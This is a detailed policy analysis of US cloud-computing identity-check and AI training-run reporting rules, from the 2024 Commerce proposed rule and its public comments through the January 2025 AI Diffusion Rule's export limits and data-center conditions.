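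The department assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checks. Each check would take a manager 20 minutes and cost $39. The table shows the department's annual estimates for the whole industry, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
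| Developing a program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking customers and keeping records | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The notice gives an overall range of $270,672 to $171.7 million. The low total comes from a second calculation at a 3% discount rate, but this makes little difference. The high total is about 620 times the low one, mainly because the department did not know how many companies or accounts the rule would cover. The high total is equal to about $93,000 a year for each company.

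Even the high estimate, which covers the time of managers and lawyers, leaves out the cost of engineers, software, secure storage and foreign resellers' own programs. It also assumes that a provider opens at most 1,000 new accounts a year, which is low for the largest providers. At the department's rate, a company that opened a million foreign accounts would spend $39 million on checks.

The department estimated that reviewing notifications would cost it $409,200, assuming two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. The department did not put a value on the rule's benefits because it lacked data on how many attacks used rented servers, so readers cannot tell from the notice whether the checks would have been worth their cost.

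### Objections to the cost and scope

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. The department received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, compared with 21 in 2021. Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote that day in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that they expected final rules before the end of the year. The department never issued final rules, so it never formally answered these comments. Its replies to similar objections are in the January notice.

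The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the department had counted the wrong companies. It preferred a census category of more than 17,000 firms that includes web hosting and data processing. At the department's high estimate per company, the rule would then cost about $1.6 billion a year. The coalition also cited a survey of global banks in which a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500. That comparison is weak, because banks usually investigate a client's money and business as well as its identity. One member's estimate is stronger evidence, because the department had budgeted nothing for engineering. The member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

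The coalition's high count depends on a broad reading of the rule. A service counts as IaaS if the customer can run software that is "not predefined," a phrase the draft does not explain. The department believed the definition included proxy services, which relay internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites near their visitors. The coalition feared it would also cover blogging platforms and virtual private networks, which people use to protect their browsing.

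Some respondents wanted the rule to reach that far. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, had argued in an earlier filing that web hosting and domain registration should count, according to the coalition. Wide coverage makes sense for tracing hackers, who can use any of these services, and the department refused to exempt small companies because attackers might turn to them. But large AI models can't be trained on services such as blogging platforms, so applying the rule only above a minimum purchase of computing power would have spared most small providers without weakening oversight of AI training.

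Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also rejected the comparison with banks because banks can rely on international standards for checking identity, whereas foreign cloud companies generally do not check it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) doubted that such intricate procedures could move from one industry to another without further changes. The department answered that each provider could design a program to suit its own risks. But the coalition replied that a provider facing fines of $250,000 or more per violation would check everyone thoroughly unless the rule specified what was sufficient.

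### Privacy and the loss of foreign customers

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but objected that providers would have to keep personal details of every foreign customer for two years, however low the risk, and that these records would themselves attract hackers. The center thought the requirement conflicted with European law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. In the notice, the department answered earlier comments on this point by arguing that European law either did not protect the data or allowed its collection under an exemption, but it did not say which exemption applied to which data. The draft also requires providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to limit which employees can see them.

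Providers would have had to question every customer, so Americans would have given up some privacy too. The center expected providers to demand passports, green cards or birth certificates, because foreigners can also hold driver's licenses. But under the draft's definition of a US person, evidence of a US address might have been enough. The center also feared that providers would keep copies of these documents in case of an audit, and asked the department to require their prompt destruction. This would have been a simple improvement, since the draft doesn't require providers to keep records on verified US accounts but doesn't tell them to delete any either.

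The coalition also based a legal argument on the same fact. IEEPA covers dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, so the coalition argued that the department could not use the act to regulate American companies' sales to American customers. The department could have replied that the rule required nothing more once a provider had established that a customer was American. No court ruled on the question.

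Other critics worried about people who depend on anonymity. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of harm to free speech online, and the coalition was concerned about users living under repressive governments. These concerns apply mainly to proxies and file storage, which a rule limited to large AI customers could have excluded.

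Most of the trade associations expected providers to lose business abroad. NetChoice (2024), which represents internet companies, thought many customers might switch to foreign providers to avoid American oversight. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) and ten other associations warned in a joint letter that foreign customers might think providers were collecting their data for the police, which could revive European objections to sending personal data to the United States. Voci added that European governments already planned to favor local cloud companies and would see the rule as support for those plans.

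These critics gave no estimate of how many customers would leave. The risk was probably greatest for cheap servers, since a customer can replace one in minutes. A company renting thousands of AI chips had fewer suppliers to choose from. The secretary had to consider competitive harm for special measures but not for the ordinary identity checks.

The Chamber proposed limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern," or at least exempting those from allies and close trading partners. This would have reduced friction with Europe and required fewer records. But providers would still have had to determine each customer's country, and hackers would have had a reason to claim to be from an exempt one. The change might also have missed resellers, which often operate from friendly countries.

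### Whether the checks would have worked

The most common objection was that capable hackers would evade the checks. They could use stolen identities or take over an honest customer's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) pointed out that a foreign hacker could also exploit the draft's distinction between Americans and foreigners by paying an American to open the account, or by inventing an American identity and signing up from an American internet address.

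Several filings relied on a September 2023 report by the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and would enlarge the market for stolen identities. The coalition quoted this conclusion to argue that the rule lacked evidence, but it also quoted the committee's admission that it had seen no rigorous studies of the tradeoffs in trying to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. The committee's conclusion therefore rested on expert judgment, as did the department's view that the checks would help.

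The department also wanted records that would help investigators trace an attack afterward, so its case did not depend on stopping every hacker. Even a customer who gives a false identity leaves a payment method and internet addresses. Evasion is harder for AI training, because a stolen credit card will not pay for a large cluster. A shell company could still sign the contract, so the beneficial ownership test would have been more useful for identifying large AI customers than hackers who rent a server for a few hours.

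Trade associations and the Institute for Security and Technology wanted providers to normally run abuse-deterrence programs, with identity checks as the fallback. Monitoring behavior can catch a hacker whose false name passes an identity check. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) quoted the company's request to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements." But the draft rule set no deadline for decisions on exemptions and no clear standard for granting them. The institute asked the department to publish minimum requirements, pause the one-year deadline while a provider set up its program, and give providers a chance to fix problems before losing an exemption. The Chamber also wanted a right of appeal.

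These changes would have made the rule a better defense against hacking but done little for AI oversight. A foreign laboratory training a large model may behave like any other good customer, so a system that looks for signs of attack could miss it. CCIA and the other signatories asked the department to split the rule in two and consider the AI reports separately.

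## The 2024 proposed rule: reporting large training runs

Draft section 7.308 contained the duty that the trade associations wanted to separate. It would have required a US cloud provider to report to the Commerce Department whenever it had "knowledge" of a "covered transaction," and to require its foreign resellers to report such transactions too. The section did not limit or forbid training. A foreign company would have needed no license or approval for a training run of any size, and the provider could have turned on the machines before filing a report.

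### Covered transactions

The draft text, which AGORA reproduces, covers a transaction made by a foreign person, or "for, or on behalf of" one, if it "results or could result" in someone training a large AI model that has capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. A transaction is any transfer of value, proposed or completed, so the term includes investments and mergers as well as sales. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is a US person, but if it rented chips to train a model for its parent, the provider might still have had to report the rental because of the words "for, or on behalf of."

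The department gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions.
- An American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model.
- An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The planned model does not meet the conditions, but after training starts, changes to the procedure or new findings about the model's abilities suggest that it will. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
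- An American company agrees to train a large model for a foreign company on machines housed in a third company's building. The American company that does the training is responsible for the report.

Without the second example, a provider could have argued that it had made an investment rather than a sale. The third example prevents a company from relying on its original plans after the model has exceeded them.

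In all four examples, the American company knows a lot about the model or the customer's plans. None covers an ordinary rental, in which a customer reserves a cluster and runs its own confidential software. Most of the objections to section 7.308 concerned such rentals.

### Deadlines and contents

A provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. In the proposed rule's first example, a signed agreement counts as a covered transaction, so a report could be due before training began. Biden's order had not specified that timing. But the proposed rule has no waiting period, so a customer who signed on March 1 and started training on March 5 would be 11 days into the run when the report was due on March 16.

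A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to file with the department within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict because the reseller's 15 days may start when it learns of the training. A reseller that learned of it 20 days after the transaction could report on day 35 and be on time, but the provider would already have missed its deadline.

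The department could respond to any report with further questions about national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer them. The provider would also have 15 days to correct a report after learning that it was wrong.

The table compares the contents of a report with what Heim and colleagues and the trade associations believed providers knew.

| Required item | Does the provider normally have it? |
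|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment | Mostly, though a customer can falsify much of it |
| Beneficial owners, including the ultimate owner | Rarely |
| Internet addresses used, with the time of each access | Yes |
| Estimated operations in the run | An upper limit from billing records |
| Expected start and end dates of training | Only the dates of the rental |
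| Type of AI chip | Yes |
| Other training practices | No |
| How the customer protects the model's weights | No |
| Security breaches in the past four years that exposed weights or source code | No |

The provider would have to certify that the whole report was true, correct and complete, including answers that only the customer could supply. In the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a shorter report, containing the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, and asks what else to include. The other required items appear only in the draft text of the rule.

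### Conditions left for later

The draft covered "dual-use foundation models," which have at least tens of billions of parameters, and any model with other "technical parameters of concern." The model also had to be able to assist malicious cyber activity, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. The draft gave no exact minimum size, and the department planned to publish the precise technical conditions later in "interpretive rules." It mentioned a computing threshold as one possibility, but the draft text did not repeat the order's interim figure of 10^26 operations.

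There is no sign that the department ever published these interpretive rules. It would have had little reason to, because such rules explain an existing regulation, and section 7.308 never took effect.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the plan was unlawful. An agency can issue an interpretive rule without taking public comment because the rule only explains what a regulation already means. But the department described its future conditions as binding, and no one could work out a number such as 10^26 from the phrase "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity." The coalition concluded that the conditions would create new legal duties and therefore needed public comment. The objection was strong, but the department could have met it by taking comment on the numbers, although this would have slowed updates in a fast-moving field.

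Without a numerical threshold, the definition could cover almost any modern language model. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered any model that could write computer code potentially capable of malicious cyber activity, and most of the latest models could. The coalition noted that even a program that generated telephone numbers could help a criminal. The law firm Morrison Foerster also warned, in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition might include every sufficiently large model. The definition of training was equally broad. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked whether it included fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model using a smaller set of data. If so, a foreign company might trigger a report by adapting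 someone else's large model for a few hours.

Judging a model by its abilities also fits poorly with a 15-day deadline. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that dangerous abilities may appear only in a later version, or go unnoticed until extensive testing or even public release. Despite its flaws, they preferred a computing threshold that would be adjusted as the technology changed. BSA (2024), which represents software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, also wanted a threshold and suggested the order's 10^26 operations. It acknowledged that this would miss powerful smaller models and include some customers using large clusters for other purposes.

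### A run close to the threshold

Even a fixed number would have left some cases uncertain. Suppose that the department had adopted the order's interim test, and that a foreign company rents 110,000 H100s in one data center for 30 days. Their combined speed is:

110,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second

This is just enough to meet the order's condition on cluster size. Thirty days is about 2.59 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 2.8 × 10^26 operations in that time. The actual number depends on how fully they are used.

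| Utilization | Operations in 30 days | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 35.5% | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the threshold |
| 40% | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.8 × 10^26 | Yes |

The customer pays for 79.2 million chip-hours in every case, so the provider cannot tell from the bill whether the run is above the threshold. The provider would have to estimate utilization to within about 4.5 percentage points to distinguish a run at 40% utilization from one below the threshold.

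Heim and colleagues describe several ways a provider can estimate the number of operations performed. Chips contain counters that record the instructions they carry out, and a provider can use these if it has access to them, which it may not in a bare-metal rental. It can also measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory, how much traffic passes between machines and how much electricity they use. These measurements are less direct. Power use, for instance, is not proportional to the work done.

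The count also depends on whether the customer is using 16-bit numbers or the faster 8-bit ones, which billing records do not show. Even a perfect count would include tests and abandoned attempts, so the total could exceed 10^26 operations when no single training run did.

### What the provider would have to know

The draft borrowed its definition of "knowledge" from the export rules. Under that definition, a provider knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. Officials may infer this awareness if the provider consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning others.

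Whether the provider in the example would have to report depends on the words "could result." The provider can calculate from the contract that the cluster is capable of 2.8 × 10^26 operations, so the draft, read literally, would require a report whatever the actual utilization, at least if the provider thought the customer might train a model. SIIA objected that almost any purchase of computing power could eventually contribute to a large model, and wanted the department to delete "could result." That objection is overstated for small purchases, since a customer who rents ten chips cannot come close to the threshold in any reasonable time.

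The proposed rule could also be read more narrowly, as requiring the provider to have some evidence about the customer's plans, because in the department's second example the American company has "reason to believe" that its partner intends to train a large model. If the customer predicted 40% utilization, the provider would know that it had to report. If the customer predicted 30%, the provider might reasonably wait, but it could not ignore the result if it later measured 40%.

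The draft is less clear about a provider that takes no measurements. Turning off its usual monitoring for one customer would look like deliberate avoidance. A provider that had never measured any customer's utilization would have a better defense. But according to the preamble, a provider also commits a violation if it fails to report a transaction it "should know" of, which might cover a provider that was only careless.

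The department evidently expected providers to do some monitoring, since each would have to describe in its yearly certification the tools it used to detect large training runs. But the draft does not require any particular tool, and a provider exempt from the identity checks would not have to file the certification. In its cost estimate, the department assumed that a manager would spend between a day and a week each year processing reports on training runs and reports from resellers.

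Most of these measurements would have been unnecessary if the department had presumed a large training run based on the size of the rental. It asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create such a presumption. One could have been a foreign customer renting enough chips to exceed 10^26 operations at 50% utilization, which a provider could check before signing the contract. The customer in the example would exceed this limit, with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the provider would report it in either case. Some reports would concern runs that stayed below the threshold, but probably not many, because few customers rent clusters this large.

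### Penalties and enforcement

Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental in the example would cost about $158 million, so the provider could face a penalty of up to $317 million for failing to report it. The department would have to explain a proposed penalty in writing and give the company 30 days to object.

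A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Giving the government false information is a separate offense that carries up to five years in prison. The department expected to treat most unintentional violations as civil matters. BSA opposed any criminal penalties because it considered the civil ones sufficient and thought the threat of prison would put American providers at a disadvantage. The possible civil penalties seem large enough to make providers take the rule seriously, especially while the definition of a reportable model remained vague.

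The provider would do much of the enforcement against foreign resellers. It could supply a reseller only if it had made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the reseller followed the reporting rules. If it found evidence of a violation, it would notify the reseller and ask for proof that the reseller was complying or had fixed the problem. If further evidence showed that the violation continued, the provider would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. The draft sets no deadline for these steps. Suspension would also cut off the reseller's other customers.

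This is the only part of section 7.308 that would take computing power away from anyone, and only because a reseller failed to report. If the reseller reported properly, its customer could keep training.

The department would have had few ways to stop a training run reported to it. The special measures applied only to customers or countries linked to malicious cyber activity. After assessing a provider's compliance, the department could recommend steps to reduce the risk that a foreigner would train a large model on the provider's machines. It could also review the transaction under an existing program that lets it prohibit certain deals in information technology. That program grew out of a 2019 order on the security of American supply chains, and the draft doesn't explain how the program would apply to a foreign customer renting American machines. A report would mainly have given officials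 a name and a date, so that they could investigate or consider using other laws.

### Objections to monitoring customers

*First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted that providers would have to determine whether a customer might be training a reportable model. The trade associations said this was impossible. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, providers could not monitor their customers' work and had no staff qualified to judge an AI model. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) added that customers would not store sensitive data with a provider that could look at it. BSA said that contracts and foreign laws restrict what providers may see.

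These objections are convincing for a model's abilities and the customer's security practices, but much less so for the size of a rental. SIIA conceded that a provider can normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and what type of machines it runs on. Those facts are enough to calculate the upper limit in the example. Heim and colleagues found that providers often already collect more detailed measurements to improve their services. The coalition mostly represents small and medium-sized companies, many of which may well lack the tools for such measurements, but they are unlikely to rent out 110,000 H100s.

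Heim and colleagues had proposed a method the month before the comment period closed. A provider would list the types of cluster it offers that could train a leading model, then run or simulate known jobs on each to learn what training looks like. It would ask customers renting these clusters to declare what they were doing and compare the declarations with its measurements. A person would investigate the doubtful cases. The provider would not need to read the customer's code or data, but a strongly motivated customer might try to disguise its work.

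The coalition asked for permission to rely on customers' declarations alone. It cited a rule for television distributors, who may rely on a program supplier's certification unless they know, or should know, that it is false. A similar limit would be essential here, because a customer trying to hide a training run would have reason to sign a false declaration. With that limit, the proposal would fit the draft's standard of knowledge quite well. A provider could accept a customer's prediction of 30% utilization unless it had its own evidence of 40%.

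Customers might also refuse to answer. SIIA expected many to regard their training methods as trade secrets, and noted that existing contracts did not require customers to share this information, so providers would have to renegotiate them. Section 7.308 does not commit the government to keeping the reports confidential. Adding that commitment would have helped, as would dropping the questions about security practices. The associations had a good case against asking a provider to certify facts about another company's internal security. CCIA and its co-signatories called the reporting requirement unworkable on these grounds, but the other questions were much closer to what providers already knew.

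### Limits in US privacy law

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, was a more serious legal obstacle. It forbids companies that store or process data for the public to give customer records to the government unless an exception applies. BSA explained that officials need a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment. They need a court order for other records and a warrant for the contents of communications. Section 7.308 would have required providers to hand over nearly the same basic details without a subpoena, along with information about the training run.

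Shortening the form would not have removed this conflict, because the Stored Communications Act protects even the customer's name, which Biden's order required in every report. SIIA argued that neither an executive order nor a regulation can override an act of Congress. The department could have replied that IEEPA, also an act of Congress, lets the president demand records of the transactions it covers. No court considered the question, but one might well have sided with the providers, because the Stored Communications Act is more recent than IEEPA and deals specifically with this kind of record.

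SIIA also argued that continuously logging internet addresses is equivalent to using a "pen register," a device that records whom someone communicates with, which generally requires a court order. This argument is weaker, since Heim and colleagues found that providers already record the addresses from which customers use their services.

One possible solution was for providers to make consent to disclosure a condition of renting a large cluster, since the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose records if the customer agrees. But BSA doubted that any of the act's exceptions applied to the proposed rule, and a court might have questioned whether consent was valid when the government had effectively required it.

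BSA suggested that foreign customers report to the US government themselves once they had access to a set amount of computing power. The provider would only check that the customer had filed the notice. This would avoid most of the conflict over customer records and let the customer keep its technical details from the provider. Officials could still use the provider's own figures as a check, but they would need a subpoena or court order to see them. If the provider had to refuse service to a customer that hadn't filed, filing would become a condition of access, but the scheme still wouldn't limit what the customer could train.

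### Allies and the choice to watch training

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted the department to postpone the AI reports until allies had adopted similar rules. They expected friendly governments to object if the US government received information about their companies' models, and thought developers might move to foreign providers to avoid being reported. CCIA and its co-signatories suggested limiting the reports to customers from "countries of concern," the same limit the US Chamber of Commerce proposed for the identity checks. A developer might have avoided such a rule by renting computing power through a company in a friendly country.

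Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why the department focused on training. The damage a model does depends on how people use it, and a criminal can download an existing one. They cited hackers who had used Llama 2, a model Meta released for anyone to run. Reporting foreign training runs would not help against such hackers. It would be more useful against a government or company building a model more powerful than those already available, because officials might learn of the project before the model was finished. The department didn't make this case in its notice. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought a clearer explanation would help persuade the industry and allied governments.

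Other respondents wanted a stronger rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) objected that the department would mostly examine providers' written procedures. It proposed that providers submit a small random sample of real cases each year to show how they had applied their identity checks and programs against abuse. The center also wanted reports on foreign customers whose use of the cloud could help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department could have based this requirement on a separate national emergency over weapons of mass destruction, which would have avoided the restriction to cyberattacks. But a small biological model may need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so providers would have had to look for signs other than a very large cluster.

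The law firm Akin reported in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) that respondents had proposed other definitions of a large model. The firm expected the department to issue a final rule with new duties for providers, though perhaps a narrower rule than the one proposed.

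## The AI Diffusion Rule's terms for data centers, January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The 2024 draft reporting rule would have required cloud providers to report certain customers but let them keep serving those customers. The AI Diffusion Rule set conditions on access to chips abroad. To fill a large data center with chips in most foreign countries, a provider would have to secure the site, limit the share of its computing power it placed there, and refuse to train the most advanced models for some customers.

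The new method relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR. BIS therefore no longer needed the emergency over cyberattacks, which had limited the 2023 order to models useful to hackers, and could also cite weapons of mass destruction, military planning and mass surveillance. The act let BIS issue a binding rule without proposing it first. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the terms and until January 15, 2026, to meet the main security standards. In May 2025, however, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

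### The data-center program of 2024

The rule built on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) validated end user program for data centers, which was about three months old. BIS had long kept a list of validated end users, foreign companies that it approves in advance so that exporters can send them controlled goods without a license for each shipment. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a BIS press release of September 30, announced that data centers could join the list.

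A year earlier, BIS had extended its chip restrictions from China to other countries where it saw a risk to national security. The new program offered data centers in some of those countries a simpler way to get chips. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), data centers could apply unless they were in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that BIS might ask operators for detailed information about their customers and security. The host government would also have to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

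Few providers had a pressing reason to apply, since exporters could still send chips to many countries without a license. The Diffusion Rule changed this by requiring a license for exports to every country, with exceptions.

### Three groups of countries

The license requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, such as the H100 (about 15,800), and some smaller chips with high processing power for their area. The exceptions depended on which group a country was in. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, calls these groups tiers.

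| Group | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allied (Tier 1) | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No license for companies based there, if they certify how they will use the chips |
| Middle (Tier 2) | All others, such as Brazil, India, Malaysia, Poland and Saudi Arabia | Small orders without a license, larger ones up to a cap, more for validated end users |
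| Embargoed (Tier 3) | Country Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | BIS normally refuses a license, as before |

BIS chose countries for the allied group based on whether their governments had measures to stop chips from being diverted and whether local companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

Unlike the 2021 and 2023 orders, the rule grouped companies by where their ultimate parent had its headquarters as well as by their own location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany could not use the German exception.

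In the middle group, one company could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, as long as it bought directly rather than through a distributor. Above that, exporters needed a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP. To convert the cap to H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The table gives the main limits. The allowances for validated end users are multiples of 15,825, which is almost exactly the H100's TPP, so BIS evidently had that chip in mind.

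| Limit in a middle-group country | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company's purchases in a year without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap if the government gives security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| One national validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

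The country cap limited the running total of chips over the three years, excluding those that had arrived before 2025. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted toward the total. Applicants had to submit a purchase order and normally had a year to ship, which would have made it harder to reserve part of a country's cap for later. Once a country reached the cap, BIS would refuse further licenses.

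Every country in the middle group started with the same cap, so India and Luxembourg could each have 50,000 H100s. BIS wanted companies in these countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier." The cap alone could not guarantee that they stayed short of the frontier, since 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A company that obtained most of a country's cap could have trained a very large model. BIS could still consider the buyer's plans when it reviewed a license application.

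### Universal and national status

A provider that needed more chips could apply to become a validated end user. BIS split the 2024 program into two kinds of status.

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies headquartered in the allied group | With some limits, companies headquartered anywhere outside the embargoed group |
| Where it applied | Every country outside the embargoed group | One country per approval |
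| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's total computing power | A fixed number per company in each country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required with the application and twice a year |

A company with universal status could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country there. An American company with this status also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The percentages covered all the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a client alert for lawyers, explained that the 75% minimum for allied countries was meant to extend American and allied dominance in AI infrastructure.

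Each company with national status had its own allowance, which started at about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025. The allowance rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, and then by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count toward the country cap. A country with four such companies could therefore have 400,000 H100s under their allowances by the end of 2025. BIS forecast the clusters that developers would need for the most advanced models, and set the allowances about 12 months behind that forecast.

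The rule is inconsistent about what the host government had to do. Under one passage, officials "may" seek assurances from that government before granting national status, but the guidelines for applicants require an arrangement between the two governments. Under the stricter reading, a company whose government was slow to negotiate might have been confined to the country cap in the meantime.

The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. If another company operated them, that company needed its own approval, so a provider could not avoid the conditions by running someone else's machines. The government had started to prepare for these approvals. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, announced codes for both kinds of status in the system that records US exports.

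### Security and reporting

Applicants for either status had to accept 19 guidelines. These were still in the federal code in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an unofficial copy. Applicants' data centers had to meet "FedRAMP High", the security level the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud. An accredited outside assessor would check this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

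Other guidelines dealt with influence from China and the other embargoed countries. An applicant could not have ties to their militaries or intelligence services, and had to show it did not depend on their companies for AI chips or certain network equipment. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for one of those governments. It also needed a plan to prevent the seizure of its chips, which is a risk when hardware is under another government's control.

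Twice a year, each validated end user would send BIS an inventory of its chips at every site, including any it had moved, sold or lost. National applicants also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and trusted servers nearby. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance of the server.

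The rule would give BIS the names of a national end user's customers, but it did not require either kind of company to report individual training runs. Each company had to monitor its own compliance, keep records for five years, admit inspectors and notify BIS if it failed to meet a condition. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

### What remote customers could do

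The restriction on training applied to "controlled" models, generally those that had taken at least 10^26 operations to train and whose developers kept the weights private. Without permission from BIS, a validated end user could not train one outside the allied group, even for an American developer. It also could not rent out computing power anywhere, including the United States, to train one for a company headquartered outside the allied group.

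This restriction also covered the validated end user's parents and subsidiaries, which closed the gap that the 2024 draft had left for foreign subsidiaries. A provider with universal status would have violated the conditions of that status if its Malaysian subsidiary had trained a controlled model.

Foreign providers had similar duties. A cloud company in France that bought advanced chips under the allied exception would have to certify that it would not use them without permission to train controlled models for customers from outside the allied countries. Unlike the 2024 draft, the Diffusion Rule could reach a foreign company that rented out its own chips, because the company needed chips subject to US export controls.

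BIS described the buyer's promise differently in the preamble and in the certification itself. In the preamble, the buyer promises not to provide access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, which could rule out renting a very large cluster for any purpose. The certification mentions only access "for training" such a model, so a customer could rent the same cluster for other work. The 2024 draft was similarly unclear because it covered transactions that "could result" in training.

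Customers anywhere could still use finished models through a provider's interface or rent chips to run such models themselves. BIS promised not to restrict these uses at validated data centers unless it imposed equivalent limits on American ones. A provider could also fine-tune a controlled model, using up to 25% as many operations as the original training took.

These exceptions left open much of the earlier gap in the chip controls. The guidelines barred work for Chinese military and intelligence bodies, as well as censorship and other human rights abuses. But they did not generally prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia to train a model with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS did not restrict remote access more directly until November 2026.

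Providers would still have had to estimate the size of customers' training runs. BIS required "end user due diligence" but did not specify what to measure, and it did not let providers rely on a customer's word. A provider that misjudged utilization might have lost its access to chips, whereas under the 2024 draft it would have faced a penalty for a missing report. Large providers would probably have set their own limits well below 10^26 to be safe.

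### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owns AI chips equivalent to 1 million H100s. It has 750,000 in the United States, 200,000 in Ireland and Japan, and 50,000 in India. It wants to buy another 100,000 for a new data center in Malaysia. The table compares this plan with a smaller one.

| | Limit | With 100,000 new chips | With 75,000 new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
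| Share in Malaysia | 7% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Share outside the allied group | 25% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Share outside the United States | 50% | 31.8% | 30.2% |

The larger plan breaks only the limit for a single country. To find the most chips the company can install, let x be the number in Malaysia:

x ÷ (1,000,000 + x) = 0.07, so x ≈ 75,300

The company needs about 13 chips elsewhere for each chip in Malaysia. To put 100,000 chips there, it must first add about 329,000 in other countries. A provider growing quickly at home would therefore have faced no fixed ceiling on its expansion abroad, but one that built mainly abroad would soon have had to stop.

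The company could instead have considered national status in Malaysia, which allowed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. But the 7% limit covers everything that a company with universal status owns, so adding national status probably would not have let it exceed that limit. It would have had to choose between installing the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and having one approval for the whole world.

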